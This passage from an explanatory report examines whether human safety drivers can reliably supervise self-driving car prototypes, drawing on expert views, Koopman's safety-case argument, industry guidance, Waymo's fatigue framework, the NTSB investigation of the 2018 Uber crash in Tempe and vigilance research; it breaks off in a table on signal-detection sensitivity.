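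Two years earlier, Cummings had criticised partial automation for car owners when commenting on the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla did not brake for a truck turning across a Florida highway. She told the Associated Press, in Lowy's *Are humans ready for self-driving cars?* (2016), that drivers in partly automated cars were "a disaster in the making", and that a system that needs a person to notice something and act in less than several seconds will lead to crashes.

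Lowy also quoted Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina professor who studies the technology, on another cause of inattention. Smith said people tend to take one ride, get through ten minutes without crashing and conclude that the system must be ready. Someone who reasons like this may stop watching even before getting bored. Safety drivers see many more of the car's mistakes than a first-time passenger does, which should protect them from this error at first, but less so as the mistakes become rarer.

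John Leonard, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the broadest claim when he told the New York Times in 2017 that the idea of a human as "a reliable backup is a fallacy". CityLab repeated the remark in a discussion of Level 3 cars, though its wording is not limited to them. The claim depends heavily on what "reliable" means. A person who catches nine in ten dangerous errors is not a reliable backup by engineering standards, but can still prevent many crashes.

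Christian Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University who had worked on automated vehicles since the 1990s, thought the job was possible but grew harder as the cars improved. He told CityLab that at high speed people find it hard to stay vigilant, and even to keep some of the muscle memory for controlling a car. Like Templeton, he thought cruder systems were safer in one respect. He recalled an early adaptive cruise control that could detect only moving objects, so drivers knew they had to be ready whenever the traffic ahead stopped.

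Gerdes always had a second person in his test cars rather than relying on one, and he tested on tracks instead of public roads. He also suggested that the car could signal backup drivers when they need to be especially alert. This would help with hazards the software can recognize as difficult, such as a confusing junction, but not when it has misread the scene and detects nothing unusual.

### Casner, Hutchins and Norman

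In *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016), Stephen Casner of NASA, Edwin Hutchins of the University of California, San Diego, and the design writer Donald Norman argued that the obstacles to full autonomy might take some time to overcome, while manufacturers were already producing partly automated cars for consumers. Introducing the article on his website, Norman (2016) singled out mostly automated vehicles as a major challenge and wrote that he had long been concerned about the dangers of the transition. Like Bainbridge, he did not consider a mostly automated machine a safe intermediate stage.

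Two proposed remedies concern how the car and driver work together. Norman, in *The Human Side of Automation*, called for engineers to treat the driver and the automation as a team. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, proposed moving towards minimum training standards for people who drive partly automated cars. Safety drivers already receive far more training than owners, so such standards would change little for them. Norman's proposal would change more, because a test driver who has to guess whether the car has detected a cyclist is getting little help from the automation.

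### Where the critics disagree

Leonard's remark and Cummings's interview come closest to rejecting the role. Bainbridge, Gerdes and Norman would keep a person involved, but with better support. They disagree partly about whether inattention can be cured. Cummings considered boredom close to hopeless, while Bainbridge thought practice and alarms could help with slower failures, and Gerdes thought a second person and better signals could help.

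Ragunathan Rajkumar told CityLab that backup drivers, being human, will always be distracted, as critics argue, but that the cars would clearly be more dangerous without them. He considered road testing indispensable, so he saw no option except to proceed slowly until the technology is reliable. He also wanted a second person in the car and cameras to check that drivers were watching the road.

An incident in Austin gave some support to his view that an unfinished car is worse off without anyone on board. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described a Tesla robotaxi driving towards an oncoming train and presented the near miss as evidence that the cars still needed human monitors. A single near miss can't show how often monitors succeed, but it is evidence against the extreme view that a person in the car adds nothing.

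The critics also disagree about whether anything could replace the driver as a check on unfinished software. Cummings told Martin that regulators should certify self-driving cars by their performance in an agreed set of tests, as they do human drivers. She suggested strict vision tests at first, which could be relaxed as the sensors improved. Her proposal is very close to the exam that Shladover's group told California it could not design. Passing a vision test would be useful evidence, even if it fell far short of proving a car safe. But if Shladover was right about full assurance, a car that passed would still need supervision or tight limits on where it could go.

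Marc Green argued in *Death By Uber 4* that the Uber driver's loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble. He objected to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the driver. If he is right that a long run of uneventful trips causes inattention, then warning drivers to concentrate, or firing those who don't, won't remove the main cause.

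Taking the driver out of the same car on the same road would not safely remove that cause either, because there would be one fewer check on the software's undetected errors. Ending reliance on safety drivers therefore requires another change as well, such as keeping the prototype on a track, as Gerdes did, or fitting an independent system that can brake faster than a person.

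## The view that supervision works only when it is engineered

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who advises companies on self-driving car safety, agrees with the critics that a person watching a machine that usually works will grow complacent, but he still thinks companies can test safely on public roads. In *A Way Forward for Safe Self-Driving Car Road Testing* (2018), written after the Tempe crash, he argued that companies shouldn't have to prove their software is perfect, but should have to explain why their testing is safe enough "beyond simply saying that a safety driver is sitting in the vehicle".

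Engineers call such an explanation a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Koopman says a test car and its driver should together be as safe as one person driving an ordinary car. Templeton proposed a similar comparison but had to guess how often drivers miss errors. Koopman wants the company to produce the evidence, preferably for independent reviewers.

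A record without deaths is weak evidence that a test program is safe. Koopman's *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* puts the rate for ordinary American cars at roughly one pedestrian death per 500 million miles. At that rate, a hypothetical test fleet driving 5 million miles a year would kill a pedestrian about once a century. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still probably get through its first few years without a death. So a company testing these vehicles has to measure events far more common than fatal crashes, such as lapses of attention and slow takeovers.

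### Koopman and Osyk's safety argument

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, say that a safety case for road testing has to support three claims: the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, the supervisor manages failures adequately, and the software fails in ways that a person can supervise. Koopman's 2018 essay includes two more conditions: the driver needs some way to know that the software is making a mistake, and the car must obey when the driver acts. All five must hold each time the software makes a dangerous error.

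First, the driver has to be alert, and a limit on working hours doesn't show that drivers are. Britain's 2015 code of practice for testing asked companies for robust procedures against fatigue. Koopman approved, but he also wanted data from the road showing that these procedures kept drivers alert. A company under commercial pressure may let drivers skip breaks, and if it fires the sleepy ones, their replacements will have just as much trouble staying awake. He would accept a crew of two if the company could show that pairs stay attentive for a whole session.

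An alert driver still has to notice the error. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian may drive normally until the moment it should have braked. Koopman suggested a windscreen display that outlines every pedestrian the software has detected, so that the driver can see when it has missed someone. A company could test how well its drivers notice errors by staging some on a closed track and counting how many they catch. This would give an estimate of the miss rate that Templeton lacked, though probably one that is too low, because drivers on a track expect something to go wrong.

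The driver then needs enough time to respond to the car's errors. The company has to compare how long its drivers take with how long they have, and keep checking both on the road, since distracted drivers respond more slowly. According to Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the delay between when a person could perceive a problem and when they start to respond ranges from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds in complex situations. Because that range is so wide, the slowest responses matter most, and an average response time is poor evidence that drivers will respond in time.

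A driver can also respond quickly but wrongly, for example by swerving into an occupied lane. Evidence on whether drivers choose the right response would come from testing them on realistic failures, often enough to catch fading skills, and from reviewing each real takeover.

Finally, the car has to give up control when the driver takes over. Koopman wanted companies to design the takeover mechanism to a recognised functional safety standard such as ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in road vehicles. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues (2022) describe a compromise in the design in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*. If the lightest touch switches the system off, a driver who taps the accelerator after hitting a pothole may do so without noticing, and then nobody is driving. But checking that the driver meant to take over delays real takeovers. They recommend a second alert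 when the car has gone into manual mode and the driver seems to be doing nothing.

All five steps must succeed, so small weaknesses add up, and excellent training can't make up for a driver who is asleep. As an invented example, suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time when the ones before it have succeeded. All five then succeed only 77% of the time, and nearly one dangerous error in four gets past the driver. At 99% per step, about one in 20 still does.

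The most unusual part of the argument is Koopman's claim that the software's failure pattern has to be "appropriate" rather than low. If the car tries to leave the road every few seconds, the safety driver should end the test. If it errs fairly often, the driver stays attentive, and the main dangers are that the driver will respond wrongly or eventually tire. Rarer errors lead into what Templeton called the "valley of danger".

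Koopman and Osyk therefore require the safety case to account for both the failures the company expects and how well people can supervise that pattern of failures. A company should review the case as its software improves, and may need to tighten supervision rather than relax it. Their curves illustrating the valley are hypothetical, so a company can't use them to tell whether its own cars are in it.

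### What the industry asks of drivers

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE International, wrote the most detailed public guidance on choosing and managing safety drivers. The guidance, AVSC (2019), is voluntary and applies to people who supervise Level 4 and 5 prototypes from inside the car.

Candidates need three years' driving experience and no serious traffic violations in the past three years. They also take a driving assessment and a drug test and undergo a criminal background check. Interviewers look for someone who is interested in new technology but not "naively confident" in it, and who expects the car to fail.

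Training starts with ordinary driving on a closed course, including emergency manoeuvres. Trainees then learn each sensor's weaknesses so that they can anticipate errors. On the track, actors perform scripted movements around the car while the trainee learns how the software normally reacts. Instructors then introduce faults and situations beyond the system's abilities. Companies should never inject faults on public roads. Trainees must pass written and practical tests before they go onto public roads, where experienced staff supervise them at first.

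Once drivers are working, the company should brief them at least daily on software changes and known limitations. This would help with the complaint about software updates that Chu and colleagues heard from drivers in China. The consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving as a baseline. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for this job, and refers companies to the legal limits for pilots, lorry drivers and train crews. Drivers may not use personal devices while the car is moving, and the crew should talk only about its safe operation. Restricting conversation reduces distraction, but it also removes some of the relief from boredom that Templeton expected from a second person.

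Companies should also monitor the driver's state. A monitoring system can either warn the driver in real time or record data for staff to review periodically. Periodic review can reveal bad habits, but it happens too late to correct the recorded lapses.

AVSC accepts that vigilance gets harder as the technology improves, yet it recommends a crew of two specifically for early-stage testing. A company that follows this advice may remove the second person as watching becomes more monotonous. Uber had gone from two operators to one before the Tempe crash.

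The practice covers driver alertness and correct responses better than it covers the other parts of Koopman and Osyk's argument. It sets no maximum for missed errors or response times, and it leaves the software's behaviour and reliability to other tests. A company could therefore follow all of it and still not know whether its car and driver are as safe as an ordinary motorist.

SAE International included much of this material in its standard J3018. The current edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), covers Levels 3 to 5, but only when the test driver is in the vehicle. With this edition, SAE raised J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice, though companies have to follow it only if a regulator or contract requires it.

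A newer document, SAE's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), sets out a procedure for approved examiners to certify test drivers' skills. Drivers can present the certificate to employers. Certification should make it easier to compare drivers from different companies, but an examination can't show how attentive someone will be after a hundred uneventful trips.

### Waymo's fatigue framework

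Waymo learned about inattention from tests in 2012 and 2013, when it was still a Google project. It let employees from outside the development team supervise an early system on freeways. They had two hours of training and knew the car was recording them, but some used personal devices a great deal and some fell asleep. By the end, every participant had shown clear inattention. Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes.

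The figures show that warning people and filming them isn't enough to keep them attentive. They are not a miss rate for professional safety drivers, because the people tested were briefly trained employees using a freeway system. The experience helped persuade Waymo to pursue Level 4 cars, though it still needed people to supervise the prototypes.

The framework it published in August 2022 contains twenty countermeasures for preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue before, during and after a drive. Prevention includes teaching drivers about sleep and scheduling shifts to limit fatigue. If start times have to change, for example, they should move later from one day to the next, because moving them earlier disrupts sleep more.

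Drivers also rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they begin or resume work. Those who score six or above should consider an extra break and then retake the survey. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use the answers to measure performance, since that would give drivers a reason to exaggerate how alert they feel.

If a driver has had little to do for a while, the car can ask a question about the driving conditions, which the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. This relieves the monotony, and a missed answer may be a sign of fatigue. One missed answer can prompt another question, and a second can prompt a call from support staff. If the results suggest serious fatigue, the car may have to pull over. Drivers must be free to ignore a question when the traffic needs their attention.

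Bainbridge objected that operators can fill in a log without noticing what they are writing. A question about the road ahead is a better check because it is harder to answer without looking. But the research that Favaro and colleagues cite found only short-lived gains in alertness from such questions.

A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head. If it detects fatigue or distraction, the driver may get a tone, a flashing light and a vibration in the seat. Several remote staff then watch the video and independently rate the driver's drowsiness. They also routinely watch other drivers and don't know which videos the camera has flagged, so the flag can't bias them. If one of them spots serious fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor should act at once, while other raters confirm the judgement.

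Mitigation can mean giving the driver a break, assigning a task away from the road, or sending someone to collect both driver and car. Waymo's transport contractors employ the drivers, so several of these measures depend on the contractors being willing to lose some driving time.

The framework also contains the best evidence against treating a second crew member, which Templeton and Gerdes both favoured, as a sufficient safeguard. Favaro and colleagues found that the second person sits in the wrong place to see the driver's face and may be busy with other work. Drivers took pride in not seeming tired in front of a colleague, and colleagues who got on well were reluctant to report each other. Some drivers stopped judging their own fatigue and assumed all was well until the other person spoke up. The second person can get tired too. These findings come from listening sessions and internal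 observations, without figures. They concern detecting fatigue, so they don't show that two people spot no more hazards than one.

Waymo's framework mostly addresses fatigue that drivers don't choose. It gives less attention to alert drivers who deliberately pick up a phone or trust the car too much. Favaro and colleagues accept that most research on the individual measures comes from other kinds of work, and that more is needed to validate them for supervising automation. They give no figures for how much the programme reduced fatigue or the number of errors that drivers missed. In a safety case, the framework is good evidence that a company is trying to keep drivers alert, but not of how well it succeeds.

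### The two errors of a driver monitoring system

A driver monitoring system can miss an inattentive driver or warn an attentive one. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes judging a driver's state from the body, from behaviour, or from the vehicle, including how the steering wheel moves. Vehicle data is much less useful while the software is steering, because the wheel's movements then reveal little about the person. Monitoring therefore relies mostly on cameras, with attention inferred from signs such as closed eyes or a turned head.

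Signs of inattention are ambiguous. A driver who looks down for two seconds may be reading a message or checking the speed. Engineers therefore choose a threshold, such as how long a driver may look away before an alarm sounds. A shorter limit catches more real lapses but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system checks whether the driver is attentive every 20 seconds during five hours and 40 minutes at the wheel. The driver is inattentive at 20 of the 1,020 checks and attentive at the other 1,000.

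| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inattentive moments detected | 90% | 60% |
| Share of attentive moments that trigger an alarm | 10% | 1% |
| Lapses detected | 18 | 12 |
| Lapses missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms as a share of all alarms | 85% | 45% |

The sensitive setting detects six more lapses but produces 90 more false alarms. It classifies attentive moments correctly nine times out of ten, but most of its alarms are still false because attentive moments far outnumber lapses. A driver who hears a false alarm every three or four minutes may well start ignoring every alarm. Alarms are easier to take seriously with the cautious setting, but the system misses eight lapses.

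Better cameras can reduce both errors, and so can a second check like the one Waymo's human raters provide. If the raters rejected nine in ten of the 100 false alarms and confirmed nine in ten of the 18 real ones, a supervisor would hear about roughly 26 cases instead of 118. But the raters need time to watch the video, so although they can identify a driver who has been getting drowsier for ten minutes, they can't intervene in time when a driver looks away for two seconds as a child steps into the road.

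The right setting also depends on what happens after an alarm. Koopman thinks monitoring should become "attention management", in which the car drives more cautiously when the driver isn't paying enough attention and comes to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond. He was writing about Level 2 cars, but the idea also applies to a prototype. It makes the alarm harder to ignore, but it also makes false alarms more dangerous, since a car that slows for no reason can surprise the traffic behind.

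### What the procedures leave unsolved

Critics can accept all of these measures but still argue that they reduce the attention problem without removing it. As Cummings's remarks about daydreaming drivers suggested, a camera can't confirm that a driver is thinking about the road. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives the hypothetical example of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs, which keeps its driver ready to brake. If the car had instead stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver would be ready when it drove through the next one. That driver could be rested, sober and looking straight ahead, so none of the checks would detect a problem.

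According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of research on drivers, watching the road does not ensure a timely and adequate response when automation fails. In one experiment it describes, even drivers who were watching the road let the car stray out of its lane. Explicit takeover requests improve responses, and the review treats failures that come without one as the worst case.

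Waymo researcher Favaro told Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that cameras can help but that technology alone won't solve the problem. Koopman could reply that supervision only has to meet his ordinary-driver standard, and that a company should stay off public roads if it can't show that its supervision does. His position would be coherent, but not very reassuring while companies can test without publishing such evidence.

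If a human backstop is insufficient by itself, someone also has to check the driving system. *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021), from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, includes a section on requiring certification for automated driving systems at Level 3 or higher. Certification would be most useful before a company sells the cars or removes the driver. It is less useful for a prototype, which is on the road partly because it isn't ready to pass. Until it is ready, the company has to limit where and how fast the car drives, or add safeguards that don't depend on anyone on board, so that a driver's lapse doesn't necessarily cause a crash.

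## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Defenders of safety drivers, critics of relying on them, and those who want supervision properly engineered can all cite the crash in support of their views. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but does not assign blame.

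### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo XC90 SUV. On the evening of 18 March, the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. It had been on public roads for 39 minutes, the last 19 in automated mode. Just before 10 p.m., it was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

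| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", predicting either no movement or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
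| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, predicts a collision and holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
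| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and likely goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle was usually to follow its lane. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared, even though she was steadily crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people to do this.

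By the time the software predicted a collision, preventing it would have taken harder braking than Uber's engineers allowed. They had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. When more was needed, the software delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision entirely. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

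Removing the one-second pause would probably have made only a modest difference. The car had 1.2 seconds left before impact, but it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking at the rate it was allowed to increase braking.

### What the safety driver was doing

A camera inside the car recorded the safety driver's gaze. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, along the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

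She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet recorded no input from her after she re-engaged the system 19 minutes before the crash. Records from the streaming provider showed that her account streamed a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

The NTSB found no evidence that the safety driver was fatigued and ruled out inexperience. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, so limiting stints to an hour or two would not have prevented the crash. She had completed three weeks of training and, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, had supervised the car in automated mode for 152 hours and driven this loop 73 times. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a bonus for her performance in late 2017. Despite some earlier traffic violations,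 she was in most respects the kind of trained employee defenders of safety drivers have in mind.

### The missing safeguards

Volvo sells the XC90 with a system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. The system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber's software did not fully replace the Volvo system, because it would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

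Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the system was designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at the time. But the system would probably still have helped a great deal. When Thatcham Research, in Britain, recreated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

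Until the autumn of 2017, a second crew member sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then made recording easier by installing a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to put more test cars on the road. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cited a New York Times report that the company did this despite some employees' safety concerns. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Waymo's researchers later found that a second crew member is poorly placed to detect fatigue, but a colleague would surely have found it easier to notice that the driver was watching a television programme.

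Uber could also have caught the phone use on video. Its managers said they checked footage from the cabin cameras at random, but they did so infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks found 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. Uber's rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in the Tempe crash.

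The group had more than 1,000 employees, including a technical safety team, but no formal safety plan and no operational safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Some rules therefore went largely unenforced. For example, Uber had a drug-testing policy but never tested this driver, even after the crash.

Arizona required very little of companies that tested with someone in the car. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required a written safety statement only from companies testing empty cars, so Uber was exempt because it had a safety driver. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that the state's oversight committee had met only twice and that Arizona had collected no information from companies to monitor their safety.

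### Enough time, but no attention

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still finishing a bend, where drivers do not usually look outside their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before impact, just as Herzberg entered the lane next to the car's. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. The NTSB estimated that the driver had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, depending on when the driver first noticed her.

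Herzberg becomes visible in the dashcam footage only about two seconds before impact, which makes this estimate look doubtful. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably more than the footage suggests. In a police re-enactment, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away. That officer knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed Herzberg later. A safety driver might also have waited briefly to see whether the car would brake, which could have used up much of a two-second margin.

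The NTSB also concluded that the driver's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". It relied on research in settings such as air traffic control and simulated industrial plants.

Both conclusions can be true, because one concerns what an attentive person could have done and the other how likely the driver was to be attentive. The available time alone suggests that Uber needed a more conscientious driver, but the finding about complacency implies that Uber should have expected some drivers to stop watching and prepared for it.

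It is harder to show that complacency explains this driver's behaviour. She was already streaming the programme about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that drive can't be why she started. After dozens of uneventful laps, she may have come to believe that she could watch television safely, or she may have been unusually willing to break rules. The evidence from one driver doesn't settle which explanation is right.

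### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB gave as the probable cause the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed the following as contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture.
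- Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.
- Insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's Department of Transportation.

The NTSB did not mention the Volvo braking system in its probable-cause statement, but it found separately that disabling the system without fully replacing it increased the risk. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, emphasised Uber's part when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Prosecutors later charged the driver, and some critics objected to the NTSB's choice of probable cause, but the NTSB's conclusions are not findings of legal fault.

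### Three readings of the crash

Defenders of safety drivers can argue that the job was possible and that this driver wasn't doing it. Uber had also given up two precautions that Rajkumar recommends, a second person in the car and cameras that someone actually uses to check on the driver. Uber's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so the cars and drivers must have handled many such crossings safely. But those laps total only about 560,000 miles, and by Koopman's reckoning even a perfect record over that distance would have been weak evidence of safety.

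Critics can cite the NTSB's statement that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was predictable except for its exact time and place. Like Green, he linked the driver's inattention to her many successful laps. He also thought Uber's managers had become complacent, because they removed the second crew member when testing seemed to be going well.

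The 18 phone violations give critics some further support because they make it hard to dismiss the Tempe driver as a single bad hire. They don't show how common phone use was, because Uber usually checked the video only after a report.

On the engineering view, Uber's main mistake was relying so heavily on one person's attention. This view draws on the NTSB's finding that how dangerous a prototype's limitations are depends on the safeguards around it. Uber's programme also did not meet several conditions in Koopman and Osyk's safety argument. The company had little evidence that its drivers stayed alert. The car drove normally until just before the crash, and gave the driver no sign that it had misclassified Herzberg or was delaying braking.

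The engineering view fits the evidence best. It is consistent with both of the NTSB's conclusions about attention, and the safeguard in Volvo's simulation would probably have helped even if the driver had kept looking at her phone. But we can't tell from the crash whether a company that had kept every safeguard would have been as safe as an ordinary motorist.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads straight after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its offices in Pittsburgh.

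| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed in automated mode | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| People in the car | One | Two, both watching the road |
| Volvo's collision warning and braking | Off in automated mode | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second pause, then hard braking only if it would prevent the collision | No pause, and hard braking even if it would only reduce the impact |
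| Path prediction | Discarded earlier positions after each reclassification | Keeps earlier positions and allows for jaywalking |
| Cabin camera | Managers occasionally reviewed recordings | A chime sounds when the driver looks away for several seconds, and a supervisor gets a report |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours, with a compulsory break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 |
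| Safety management | Head of operations doubled as safety manager | Separate department under an experienced safety manager |

Uber continued to use safety drivers, and doubled the number in each car, but relied on them less. It also solved the technical problem that had led it to disable the Volvo system. Engineers moved Uber's radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority when both signaled the car to brake. This took about nine months, which suggests that Uber could have done it before the crash if it had delayed its tests.

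In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard, because Uber had just studied this crash in detail.

### What became of the recommendations

Two of the NTSB's six recommendations were for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards. They asked it to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and to check whether the company had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of its drivers. These assessments were voluntary. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had held permits to test in California alone at the start of that year. Jennifer Homendy, an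 NTSB board member, objected to relying on words like "should" and "encourage" instead of "shall", according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety. The lack of agreement is a reasonable objection to grading a car's ability to recognise pedestrians. It is much less persuasive about safety drivers, because a regulator can check whether a company reviews its cabin video without an agreed measure of how well the software drives.

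The NTSB asked Arizona to require each company to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. The NTSB's page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, lists NHTSA's response to the two recommendations it received as unacceptable, and the two recommendations to Arizona as still awaiting a response. According to the page, there were still no federal requirements for managing the risks of testing on public roads.

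The NTSB has closed the other two recommendations, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. In one, it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell states about the crash and encourage them to review companies' plans. In the other, it asked Uber to finish setting up its safety management system. The NTSB closed the Uber recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving group.

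Pennsylvania had already acted on its own. Officials there told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced their July 2018 guidance. The guidance called for measures against inattention and, for tests above 25 mph, either a second crew member or extra training for a driver working alone. The permit process was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had permits and used two people in each car.

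Federal regulators became more active in 2026. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first national performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

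Performance standards would address how well the software drives, not whether a test driver is watching. Transport secretary Sean Duffy came closer to the NTSB's concerns about Uber when he asked Congress that month for mandatory safety management systems, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The Department of Transportation's national strategy followed in September but created no new binding obligations, as Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) explains.

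## Can a trained person keep watching?

Relying on safety drivers means assuming that they stay attentive through each shift and through weeks of uneventful driving. Researchers can measure a vigilance decrement within an hour or two, but complacency that builds over weeks is much harder to study because few volunteers will spend a month in a simulator. Most of the evidence is therefore about the shorter timescale.

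### Radar operators and the clock test

The research began with well-trained people who had every reason to concentrate. During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review from the US National Research Council, the observers missed more blips the longer they watched, and submarines got past them.

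The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, military personnel spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later experimenters found the same pattern in many other tasks. Typically, at least half of the eventual loss came in the first 15 minutes, and the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes.

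People who report fewer signals may be perceiving less, or they may want more evidence before they respond. Psychologists separate the two by counting false alarms as well as detections. They convert the share of signals detected (H) and the share of non-signals wrongly reported (F) into z-scores, which are positions on a normal curve measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). The figures below are invented.

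| | Signals detected | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
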